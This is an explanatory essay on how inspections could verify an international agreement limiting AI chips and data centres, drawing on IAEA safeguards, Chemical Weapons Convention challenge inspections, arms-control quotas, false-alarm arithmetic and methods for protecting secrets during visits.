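Since the early 1970s, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement has allowed the agency to carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. The agreement normally requires at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections at plants with the most sensitive material, and a week elsewhere. Operators get no warning of an unannounced inspection and a little warning of a short-notice random inspection.

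Unannounced visits have become more important as the IAEA has moved towards "integrated safeguards", which assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole. In 2010, Avenhaus and Krieger expected the agency to replace some scheduled visits at certain facilities with unannounced ones. In the European Union, the regional inspectorate Euratom would keep its regular visits, and the IAEA would add unannounced ones.

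Interim nuclear inspections take place between the detailed checks of nuclear material at the end of each accounting period, typically a year. During them, inspectors mostly use simple methods, such as checking seals and comparing the equipment with the declared design. The same division would suit data centres, with one long scheduled visit a year for upkeep and short random visits to look for cables and broken seals.

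Random visits can't replace scheduled ones for every kind of material. Avenhaus and Krieger cite IAEA estimates that making bomb parts takes from seven days with plutonium metal to a year with low-enriched uranium. A 90% chance of detecting a theft within a year requires between two and three random visits a year, by the formula above with q at 0.95. The same chance of detecting it within seven days requires 126 visits a year, and it would then be simpler to station inspectors at the plant or rely on cameras.

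At some uranium enrichment plants that use centrifuges, inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking. That gives the operator time to cover sensitive equipment, but not to reverse a large change to the pipes between the centrifuges. The parties could apply the same principle to a data centre by measuring how quickly technicians can disconnect 20 pods and setting the notice time below that.

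### Drawing the dates fairly

An operator may suspect that supposedly random visits are timed to coincide with its product launches, and other governments in the agreement may suspect that inspectors are avoiding a powerful country's sites. Choosing visits by a random draw that everyone can check would address both suspicions. It would also make the inspector's announcement credible, which Maschler's result depends on. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections and a public randomisation device.

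The simplest method is an open draw with two secret numbers, like the one for choosing pods during a visit. Each morning the inspectorate and the operator exchange numbers from 0 to 39 in sealed envelopes, open both, add the numbers and divide by 40. The remainder identifies a site. If the numbers are 27 and 31, the sum is 58 and the remainder is 18. Every site is equally likely as long as one side chooses its number at random, whatever the other side does. A second draw can decide whether there is a visit that day.

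If the two sides are far apart, they can exchange fingerprints calculated from their numbers instead of sealed envelopes. Each side sends its fingerprint first and its number afterwards, and the other checks that they match. Nobody can work back from a fingerprint to the number, but the numbers still have to be very long, because the operator could identify one between 0 and 39 by calculating all 40 fingerprints. The side that reveals its number last can work out the result early and refuse to reveal its number if it doesn't like the result. The agreement could let the inspectors visit any site they choose that day if the operator refuses, and cancel that day's visit if the inspectors refuse.

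The drawback of an open draw is that the operator has notice of the inspection as soon as it sees the result. If inspectors then need four hours to reach the site, the technicians in the earlier example have time to restore all 20 pods.

A draw that only the inspectorate can calculate avoids this. At the start of each month, the inspectorate chooses a long secret number and gives the operator its fingerprint. The operator replies with a random number of its own. A published formula combines the two numbers with the date and the name of the site to produce a result between 0 and 1, and inspectors visit on any day when it is below 6/365, or about 0.016. This gives each site an average of six visits a year.

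The inspectorate can't influence the dates because it committed to its number before seeing the operator's, and the operator can't influence or predict them because it doesn't know the inspectorate's number. At the end of the month, the inspectorate reveals its number, and the operator checks it against the fingerprint and repeats the calculation for all 40 sites. This would expose any visit that was skipped or made on the wrong day.

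The main weakness is that anyone who steals the secret number learns every date for the rest of the month. If the number changed weekly, a thief would learn at most a week of dates. The inspectorate should also keep the number on a computer with no network connection.

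## Challenge inspections on suspicion

A random draw covers only the sites the inspected party has declared. Suppose that, besides its 40 declared sites, the party keeps 2,560 AI chips in a warehouse it has never reported. That is 20 pods' worth of chips, and with no limiters between them they could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 113 days. Inspectors could visit the declared sites every week and still not find the warehouse. Seals, cameras and repair logs wouldn't help either, because they exist only in places inspectors already know about.

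The state that requests a challenge inspection chooses the place, so the inspection can reach a warehouse. The most detailed rules for such visits are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and has 193 parties. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

### The procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any party may request an inspection of any place on another party's territory or under its control, without the support of any other state. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, but the article sets no standard of proof. The article encourages the two states to talk first, and a state asked for clarification must answer within ten days. The accuser can skip this step and request an inspection directly.

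The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It has 12 hours to decide, and three quarters of all its members, or 31 states, must vote against the inspection. The inspection therefore goes ahead if any 11 members do not vote against it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

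The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a part of its annex on verification, lists what a request must contain, including the suspected violation and the size and type of the site. The accuser can hold back the exact location until shortly before the accused state has to receive it. Nobody from either country may join the inspection team, although the accuser may send an observer if the accused state agrees. These are the main deadlines:

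| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Inspected state learns the location | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country |
| It starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after it starts, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |
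| Team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after it returns to base |

The long wait for access comes from arguments about the perimeter. The accuser marks a perimeter on a map, at least ten metres outside any building. The accused state may propose a larger one around it, and the two sides then have up to 72 hours at the site to agree. If they can't, the accused state's perimeter is used. But that state must still let inspectors into the area the accuser originally marked, so proposing a larger perimeter can delay the inspection but can't exclude any building from it. Deadlines are tighter at declared sites, where inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and, at most of these sites, get inside within another three.

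While they wait, inspectors can watch the exits, search departing vehicles, and take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. Once they are inside, the state may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the equipment isn't part of a violation.

The final report gives the facts and assesses how well the inspected state cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether that state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If there was abuse, the council considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost.

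### The same timetable for a warehouse of AI chips

The state could have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in, 12 hours before they arrive in the country and 108 afterwards. It would not have to record departing vehicles for the first 24 hours. The 2,560 chips in the warehouse would fill 320 servers. If each server took one technician 15 minutes to remove, 20 technicians could remove them all in four hours, and trucks could take them away before the recording had to begin. Staff could later drive any remaining chips out in their own cars, because the convention exempts private cars leaving the site from searches.

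Making chemical weapons can leave traces in soil, drains and equipment, so inspectors take samples, but chips leave nothing comparable. However, a day would be too short for the technicians to remove the power supply and cooling for 2,560 chips, which would need about 3.3 megawatts if they were H100s. Inspectors would find a warehouse with heavy transformers and cooling pipes but no chips. That would be suspicious, though the owner could say it was preparing the building for a customer who hadn't moved in yet.

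An AI agreement would therefore need much shorter deadlines for challenge inspections than the convention. Inspectors who already live in the country could be watching the warehouse's gates from public roads when the state learns the location. They would also need the right to search every vehicle that leaves, including private cars, and to enter within a few hours. Governments may find this hard to accept because the building could turn out to be a military computing centre. Even the convention's slower timetable is untested.

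### Why no state has requested one

No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection between its entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of a workshop for 28 experts, notes that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

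States have less drastic ways to pursue a suspicion than a challenge inspection. The U.S. government's *Condition 10(C) Report* describes diplomacy as the first step in most cases and a challenge inspection as an escalation. Diplomatic talks are private, and the OPCW publishes almost nothing about them, so outsiders can't tell how many suspicions they settle.

States have also asked the OPCW for investigations outside the formal procedure, and it has carried them out in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. States have continued to prefer this route. In November 2026 the British government accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called for the OPCW to identify those responsible and urged Sudan to complete a national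 investigation into similar allegations.

But these alternatives mostly suit cases where someone has already used a poison, and the country where it happened often wants an investigation. They don't explain why no state has asked to see a suspected secret factory in a hostile country. Such a factory is the closer parallel to a warehouse of undeclared chips.

The fear of finding nothing probably explains more. Tucker thought that inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun", such as shells filled with poison, and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies. The accuser would then lose credibility over an ambiguous report, which the accused state would present as proof of innocence. Tucker says a state considering a request would also take into account the risk of losing an intelligence source by revealing what it knew. He also mentions the fear of a retaliatory inspection, which should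 matter most to countries with many secret sites. That fear is a less convincing explanation for all 193 parties, because many have little to hide.

John Bolton, then a senior American official, told the Conference on Disarmament in 2002 that challenge inspections were meant to deter violations as well as to establish facts. The possibility of an inspection might have deterred some violations without anyone requesting one, but we can't tell from the record. It clearly hasn't deterred every use of chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the attack at Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites.

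Practical difficulties may also discourage requests. By the end of May 2025, 51 parties had still not told the OPCW which airport or other point of entry its inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. Inspectors can generally serve for only seven years, so the OPCW keeps losing people who have trained for such missions. In the workshop that Tucker reports, participants worked through a hypothetical inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex, which needed 30 inspectors. The only two airlines flying to the country each had ten free seats a day, so the team would have needed two days to arrive. Eight countries had held trial inspections by then, but with teams of only about ten.

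In 2002, some officials and analysts were already worried that the right to request a challenge inspection would lose credibility if nobody used it soon. After more than two decades without a request, the first one would be a major diplomatic event, which further discourages states from making it. An AI agreement that copied the convention would probably have the same problem unless it made these visits routine from the first year.

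### Quotas and votes in other treaties

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, made challenge inspections routine. It limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each country had to accept a certain number of visits to declared sites every year, plus challenge inspections in areas that the visiting country chose. In the treaty's early phases, the quota for challenge inspections was 15% of the number of declared-site visits, and it later rose to 23%.

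A state didn't have to give evidence to use its quota. It could send inspectors to a forest where it suspected there were hidden tanks, or to one it hadn't seen before. Choosing a place therefore wasn't an accusation, and states did use these inspections. The inspected country could refuse one, but then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty. The system worked for years among countries that had recently been enemies, but it didn't survive when relations between them collapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

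If the 40 declared sites receive 240 random visits a year, a quota of 15% would add 36 challenge inspections. The inspected party would know this maximum in advance, which limits how much a rival could use the inspections for spying or harassment. But inspectors won't find a hidden data centre in a large country with 36 visits if they choose buildings blindly. Under the quota, states don't have to publish evidence, but they still need some to decide where to send inspectors.

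Under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an Executive Council of states decides whether to inspect. A suspicion might come from the treaty's seismic stations or from a state's own satellites. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote for an inspection, and they have four days to decide. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless its opponents find 31 votes to stop it. In the nuclear case, 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining, and many governments would rather abstain than choose between two powerful countries.

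Four days of debate would do less harm after a nuclear explosion than in the warehouse case, because an underground test leaves a cavity and radioactive gases that can seep out for weeks. Nobody can move this evidence to another building. The two treaties also differ in how much they protect a state from a malicious request. A nuclear inspection needs thirty supporters, which is a strong sign that the accusation is serious, while a single determined accuser can start a chemical inspection. The quota is a compromise that lets one state act alone but limits how often it can do so.

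### Proposals for AI agreements

Wasil and colleagues suggested challenge inspections for AI agreements in 2024. They expected inspectors to look for unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the work further, into three tasks: inspectors would have to check that declared computing is what the operator says it is, that known data centres have no unexplained spare capacity, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Only the last task requires them to look beyond the declared sites.

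*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, gives less attention to challenge inspections. It compares inspections to tax audits, which look for cheating after the tax authority has collected most of the money. Its proposal would rely mainly on controls on who can buy chips and on a worldwide registry that tracked each chip from the factory to its buyer. Such a registry could also give inspectors a reason to visit a particular place. A buyer who could not show inspectors 2,560 chips listed under its name would have to explain where the chips were.

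MIRI's draft treaty provides for challenge inspections. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a ban on superintelligence, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Under Article X, the agency could carry out a challenge inspection when it had credible information about dangerous AI activities. Either a request from a party to the treaty or analysis by the agency's own information division could start the process.

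The decision to inspect would still be political. Article III of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives it to a council of 15 states, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Each inspection would need a majority, or eight votes if every state took part. None of the five would have a veto, but the accuser would have to win support, as under the test ban. Waiting for a vote seems a poor choice when technicians can remove the hardware in four hours. The council could keep the majority rule but let inspectors watch the exits as soon as a request arrives, while it debates whether to let them in.

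The later version, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would start with an Executive Council of only the United States and China. If the council decided by majority, both members would have to agree, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The chemical convention's rule excluding the accuser and the accused would leave nobody to vote. A quota of inspections for each side would work better in a treaty between two powers. It would also fit the draft's emphasis on the United States and China being able to verify compliance independently.

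The same draft would forbid anyone to keep chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. It lists challenge inspections among the ways to find existing chips, along with supply-chain records, whistleblowers, intelligence and measurements of electricity use. But 16 H100s draw only about 21 kilowatts, as many ordinary businesses do. The warehouse with 2,560 chips would draw 160 times as much. Outside evidence is therefore much more likely to reveal a violation as large as the warehouse than one just over the legal limit.

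### Evidence that could justify a visit

Wasil and colleagues list five kinds of evidence that a government could collect without the suspected country's permission, and ways a cheating country might avoid each one.

| Evidence | How a cheat might avoid it |
|---|---|
| Satellite images of cooling equipment or heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Unusual electricity use | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
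| Customs records of chip imports | Use older or locally made chips |
| Payments for AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Reports from employees or neighbours | Employ few people and enforce secrecy |

Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. Factories and cold stores need cooling, and an importer may resell chips to a university. Suppose a country has 1,000 large buildings that could hold a hidden data centre, and one of them does. If satellites detect suspicious cooling on 90% of hidden data centres and 2% of ordinary buildings, they will flag about 20 ordinary buildings and probably the real site. Each flagged building then has only about a one in 23 chance of being the hidden data centre.

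Now suppose that customs records show unexplained chip imports for half of the hidden sites and 1% of the ordinary buildings. If a building has both signs, the chance that it is the hidden site rises to about 69%. Neither sign would persuade many governments alone, but together they make a good case. This assumes that the two signs are independent, which they wouldn't be if, for example, companies that import chips legally also tend to rent buildings with heavy cooling.

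The expert workshop in 2002 based its invented accusation on a similar mixture of evidence. A doctor had heard from a worker that a plant was making gas weapons, someone on an intercepted phone call mentioned a shortage of a nerve agent ingredient, and infrared images showed unusual work at night. Each item was weak, but all three were unlikely to come from the same mistake.

A quota makes such evidence easier to use. With 36 visits a year, inspectors could check all 21 or so buildings that the satellites had picked out, without waiting for the customs records or revealing what the satellites saw. On most visits they would find a factory or a cold store, but nobody would have to treat that as a failure, because the state hadn't accused anyone in particular. Inspectors would need to visit the buildings at about the same time, or the owner of the hidden data centre could see what the first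 few had in common.

An insider such as a technician could be more valuable than any of the remote signs, because they know what is inside the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but warns that their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. It also suggests interviewing staff, whose accounts might contradict one another, and using national intelligence agencies.

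Governments can pay for information. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their reports lead to. It once awarded $83 million after the investment bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case about its misuse of customers' money. Money alone won't persuade someone who expects to go to prison for talking to foreigners. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore make it a violation to reveal whistleblowers' identities without permission. It would also require parties to offer them and their families asylum and safe travel, though a technician in a country with a secret programme would still have to get out of that country first.

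### Letting a measurement trigger the inspection

Some researchers want to remove the need for an accuser. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. It covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Their findings are preliminary because the article came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

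Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that in treaties between two countries, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time, and an international organisation provides the inspectors in 4.9% of cases. In treaties with more parties, an international organisation does so in 47.4% of cases. The researchers think this is because hundreds of states can't easily arrange to inspect one another, and because findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as political. They conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate.

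The pattern is plausible, but the 4.9% is a share of only some of the 99 mechanisms, so it represents at most four cases. The figures also describe how governments designed their treaties, not which inspectors were better at finding violations. For an agreement between only the United States and China, the same data would favor having the two countries inspect each other.

Organisations with their own inspectors use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose relying mainly on a worldwide monitoring network, with on-site inspections to follow up its findings. The network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, as well as measurements that companies agreed to share. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse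 another.

Their reason is that states have historically not requested challenge inspections of a violator backed by a great power. They give no figures. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states haven't requested inspections of countries without such backing either, so we can't tell from its record how much the backing matters. Automatic triggers would still help with most of the other reasons states don't request inspections. A software alarm doesn't expose a spy, provoke retaliation against a particular state, or leave an accuser embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

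Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that AI is in some ways harder to inspect than chemical weapons. A cluster of GPUs can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, while nerve gases such as sarin have no civilian use. The researchers also expect recruiting inspectors to be difficult, since international inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Both problems are smaller for a hardware agreement. Its inspectors have to establish whether a building contains undeclared chips, which is a factual question like whether a tank contains sarin, and a good network technician can trace cables without being an expert on AI models.

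### How many alarms would be false

An automatic trigger has to allow some false alarms, because a threshold high enough to prevent them all would miss most violations. Suppose sensors monitor the 40 declared sites, and each site has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm in any month. The sensors would then produce an average of 4.8 false alarms a year. Suppose also that there is an average of one violation per site every 100 years, and that the sensors detect 80% of violations. There would then be an average of 0.4 violations a year across all the sites, and the sensors would detect an average of 0.32 a year.

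The share of real alarms is

0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 4.8) = 1/16.

Fifteen times out of 16, inspectors would find just a faulty meter or an unusually busy week. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has run such a system on AI data centres. If violations were ten times rarer, perhaps because the agreement was working well, only about one alarm in 150 would be real.

The expense of these visits is small, since five extra a year would add only about 2% to the 240 random ones. If each violation lasts 60 days, a random visit has about one chance in 610 of taking place during one, so a visit after an alarm is nearly 40 times more likely to do so. A compliant site would face a false alarm about once every eight years. The greater danger is that everyone gets used to false alarms and stops treating them as urgent.

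Using the sensors to find undeclared sites as well would produce many more false alarms, because grid data could include thousands of factories and warehouses that no inspector has seen. With 10,000 electricity connections and the same 1% false-alarm rate, there would be 1,200 false alarms a year, far more than any inspectorate could visit. Automatic triggers are therefore much better suited to declared sites. For undeclared sites, analysts could combine grid data with other signs before they choose a building to inspect.

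### Reducing the false alarms

The inspectorate could raise the threshold, wait for a second signal, or ask the operator for an explanation before it sends anyone. The following table shows the effect of each option on the 40 declared sites, under these further assumptions. The higher threshold cuts false alarms to 0.1% per site-month but catches only 60% of violations. The second signal confirms 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. Asking for an explanation resolves 80% of false alarms, but one in ten violators avoids a visit by giving a false explanation that the inspectorate accepts.

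| Remedy | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 4.8 | 1 in 16 |
| Higher threshold | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1 in 3 |
| Second signal | 0.29 | 0.48 | 3 in 8 |
| Remote query | 0.29 | 0.96 | about 1 in 4 |

The second signal looks best here, but only if it is independent of the first. A power meter and a heat camera would both react to a heatwave, because the cooling system would work harder, so a power meter and a tamper seal are a better pair.

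In a remote query, the inspectorate might ask for the repair log, have someone carry a camera to a particular pod, or send the chips a test that only genuine ones could pass. Many false alarms should be easy to explain this way. If power use fell because 300 servers were waiting for repair, the operator could show the inspectorate those servers within minutes.

But a query also warns an operator who is cheating. Four technicians could remove the fast cables from 20 pods in two and a half hours, so a day to answer would give them plenty of time. The ten days that the chemical convention allows for clarification would be far too long. Inspectors could set out when they send the query and turn back if the answer satisfies them. Where they suspect that the operator has sold chips abroad, they can ask first and travel later. The inspectorate could also send routine queries at random to all 40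 sites, so that an operator couldn't tell whether an alarm had prompted a particular query.

The same idea would work for the visits. If inspectors make an average of six random visits a year to the example site, they needn't say that an alarm prompted a seventh. This would spare a compliant operator embarrassment and keep a cheat from learning which behaviour the sensors had detected. But if the operator can check the random draw at the end of the month, a visit on a date that wasn't drawn would stand out. The agreement could allow a few unexplained extra visits a year, much like the inspection quotas for conventional forces.

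An operator might also set off several false alarms on purpose, for example by running its cooling at odd hours, and start the forbidden run once inspectors were tired of visiting. The inspectorate should therefore find out what caused the false alarms at a site before relaxing the threshold there, and should treat repeated alarms without a clear cause as a reason for closer monitoring.

Governments would also argue about the software that triggers inspections. A threshold that produces one alarm a year in one country and five in another will look like an accusation, even if no government made it. The parties would have to agree on the thresholds in advance and test them on data from recently inspected sites. They would also need to decide who may switch off a faulty trigger. A party that could do so alone would have a veto over inspections, but if nobody could, a software error might send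 inspectors to the same compliant site every week. The parties could let the inspectorate suspend a trigger for a few days while it repairs the fault, provided that it makes random visits to the affected sites in the meantime.

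## Protecting secrets while inspectors look

An inspector looking for stray cables at the example site also sees how the operator cools its chips, which companies rent space there and where the guards stand. The owner won't want a rival to know any of this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, says an ideal check would show one party that the other is following the rules while keeping both parties' most important secrets secure. It adds that a scheme that suits road traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets. Harack and colleagues plan for the difficult case, in which armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty also has to cover.

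### What a visit reveals and what inspectors need to know

Much of what inspectors might see has no bearing on a hardware rule. The table shows what they need to learn to check each type of rule.

| What a visit can reveal | Limit on chip numbers | Interconnect limit | Rule on seals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Yes | Only for each pod | No |
| Custom hardware | Only whether it counts as an AI chip | No | No |
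| Network layout | No | Only connections that leave a pod | No |
| Security arrangements | Only the entrances chips can pass through | No | Only who opened a cabinet, and when |
| Customers and military use | No | No | No |
| Code and model weights | No | No | No |

A model's weights are the parameters it has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that code and weights could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. One advantage of an interconnect limit is that inspectors can check it without seeing the code or weights.

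The number of chips is harder to protect. Inspectors can't enforce a limit of 102,400 chips without learning roughly how many a country has, and a rival can use that number to estimate the country's computing power. The parties can't keep the number from each other, though they can keep it from the public.

### Managed access in a data hall

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state restrict what it shows during a challenge inspection, as long as inspectors can still resolve the suspicion that prompted it. This is called managed access. The convention's verification annex lists several ways to do it, and most would suit a data centre.

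The state may cover sensitive equipment. In a data hall, the operator could cover its custom servers and leave the limiters and external cables visible. The metal enclosures that Scher and Thiergart suggest for blocking radio signals would also hide what is inside a pod. But a cover can also hide a violation, so inspectors should be allowed to measure it, follow every cable that comes out of it and check how much power goes in.

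Staff may also remove papers and log off computers. At the example site, they would take down customers' names from the racks, wipe whiteboards and turn off screens that show what the chips are running. They should leave the servers on, because switching them off would interrupt users and might erase evidence. The repair log and the limiters' readings must also stay available.

The convention allows a state to restrict chemical analysis to checking whether certain listed chemicals are present. An AI agreement could similarly use a test device that reports only whether a chip's identifier is in the register, or whether a limiter passed more than 1 Mb/s.

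Under random selective access, inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms and see only those. Pod sampling already works this way. If inspectors choose 110 of the 800 pods, they learn nothing about the other 86%. This protection weakens with repeated visits. If inspectors drew a new sample on each of six visits a year, they would see about 59% of the pods by the end of the year.

The operator must not be able to choose which of the selected pods to withhold. Suppose the agreement let it refuse access to five on each visit. If 20 pods had been rewired, a sample of 110 would contain fewer than three of them on average, so a cheating operator could usually withhold them all. The detection probability would fall from 95% to about 4%.

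This is why the convention requires a state that withholds access to make every reasonable effort to settle the question another way. If the operator won't open a pod, inspectors could test its limiter, follow the cables around the outside of the enclosure and measure its power use. These checks are nearly as good as opening the pod for verifying an interconnect limit, but much weaker for a limit on chip numbers, because power use gives only a rough count. In exceptional cases, the convention also lets a state admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. One inspector from a neutral country could count the chips in a military pod and report only the number.

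### Time to cover secrets is also time to hide a violation

Suppose staff at the example site need two hours to cover equipment. That is reasonable for an honest operator, but two hours' notice also lets a cheat restore most of 20 rewired pods, which more than halves the chance of detection. Inspectors can't tell from the request whether the operator is honest.

The operator can prepare most of the covers in advance. If it fits permanent enclosures and keeps customers' names off the racks, half an hour might be enough to cover the rest. A cheat could restore only four pods in that time, and the detection probability would still be about 91%. The agreement could reasonably make the operator responsible for this preparation, since the operator knows from the start that inspectors will come.

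Inspectors could also enter immediately but stay in the corridors while staff cover the equipment. They would see little of value from there, but they would notice if someone opened a pod. They could then inspect the pods first and the offices and control rooms last, since they are more likely to see secrets there.

The owner of an undeclared building hasn't prepared for inspectors and may need several hours' notice, for instance if the building is a military computing centre. The violation there is the presence of the chips, so if inspectors watch every exit from the moment the owner learns of the visit, the owner can use those hours to cover secrets but can't get the chips out. Staff could still move servers behind a false wall, so inspectors would have to measure the rooms. Declared sites need shorter notice because a technician there can hide a violation by unplugging a fast cable, which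 watching the exits wouldn't prevent.

### Choosing inspectors and their equipment

Covers don't help much if the inspectors are spies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state receives the names and nationalities of proposed inspectors in advance and has 30 days to reject any of them. It can also object later, but once it has been told of an inspection, it can't remove an approved inspector from that team. Otherwise, a state could delay a visit by objecting to inspectors one at a time.

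States can misuse the right to reject inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. An AI agreement might let a party reject individual inspectors, up to a fixed share of the list, and have the inspectorate replace them. In a treaty between only the United States and China, letting either party reject inspectors for their nationality would make little sense, because the inspectors would probably come from the other country.

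In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests that the inspected party could require inspection teams made up of people from diverse backgrounds, who would watch one another, so that bribing one inspector would not be enough. Such a team would be harder to assemble at an hour's notice, however, unless its members already lived nearby.

Inspectors' equipment poses a similar risk, because a device for reading chip identifiers could also copy data or plant malicious software. Chemical inspectors bring equipment from an approved list, and the host state may check it when they arrive. But checking that a device looks like the approved model doesn't prove that its chips have no hidden functions. For a data centre, the inspectors could bring several identical devices, let the operator pick one at random to take apart, and use one of the others for the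 inspection. The operator would keep the device it had opened, so the inspectors would have to be willing to let a rival study it.

### The spying scandal in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts and gave it intelligence, which it needed because Iraq was hiding parts of its weapons programmes. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies.

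In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi communications. According to *The Washington Post*, American agents had hidden antennas, without the commission's knowledge, in equipment that relayed pictures from its remote cameras. American officials said they had been helping the commission find concealed weapons. But Iraq's military communications were useful for other purposes, such as planning air strikes.

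The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, so the reports didn't cause their departure. But the reports made it harder to defend the commission, which the UN replaced a year later. Inspectors returned only in November 2002. The new organisation employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments, and its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors.

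An AI inspectorate would have the same problem, because it would need intelligence to find undeclared sites. It should be able to receive a satellite image while sending back only an agreed finding. The hidden antennas are also a good reason for the operator to examine every camera and network device the inspectors install.

### Inspectors who read code

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to recognise what chips are doing from outside measurements, such as power use and network traffic. On their own, these measurements are easy to fake. For example, if training used 40% of the chips' capacity on average and serving users used 20%, a cheat could make training look like serving users by running it at half speed. Inspectors might therefore sometimes need to see code briefly.

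One proposal is for inspectors to read the code while the operator runs a permitted job, and to record external measurements of the job at the same time. Later, inspectors would only have to check that new measurements match the recorded ones. The operator could use harmless data for the recording, since a model answering questions about sport probably produces much the same measurements as one answering questions about cybersecurity. But inspectors would have to return whenever the operator introduced a new type of job, and it isn't clear how they would know that the code they were reading was the code the chips were running.

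To prevent leaks, Scher and Thiergart suggest that these inspectors live on site, with restricted communication with their home country for a period. If AI is advancing quickly, the secrets they have seen may be out of date within months or a couple of years. The job would be unpleasant, and it would be hard to find good engineers willing to do it. An inspector who can't call home also can't report a violation, so the parties would have to agree on a fixed message, such as "matches" or "doesn't match", which both sides could read before it was sent. None of this is necessary for a simple interconnect limit, which is a strong reason to prefer rules about wiring to rules about code.

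### Checking a sealed record

Inspectors could avoid seeing most secrets if the operator committed to a record without showing it to them. For a chip register with 102,400 lines, for example, the operator adds a long random number to each line, calculates a fingerprint of the result, and gives the inspectors only the fingerprints. During a visit, the inspectors pick 596 fingerprints at random, and the operator shows them the corresponding lines and chips.

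The operator can't change a line after the inspectors have chosen it, and the inspectors learn nothing about the other 99.4% of lines. But they can no longer compare whole lists to find a serial number that appears at two sites.

Cankaya applies this idea to everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. The system is a working draft from 2026, published partly so that specialists would point out its mistakes. It assumes that a government and all its companies may be cheating together, and that the other government wants to steal their secrets. It relies on network taps on each pod's external connection. In an ordinary case of a user asking a question, the system would work like this:

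1. The question enters the pod and the answer leaves it. The tap copies all the traffic without knowing which parts belong to which question.
2. The tap calculates a fingerprint for each group of data packets and sends out only the fingerprints. It doesn't add the time, because the last digits could carry a hidden message. Both sides note when the fingerprints arrive.
3. A glass splitter gives both sides the same signal. The operator calculates the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
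4. The operator keeps the data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a list of what each group of fingerprints represents.
5. Later, the other side chooses some fingerprints at random. Its request goes through a one-way link to a small group of isolated computers inside the operator's data centre.
6. The operator gives those computers the matching data, along with the details they need to repeat the computation.
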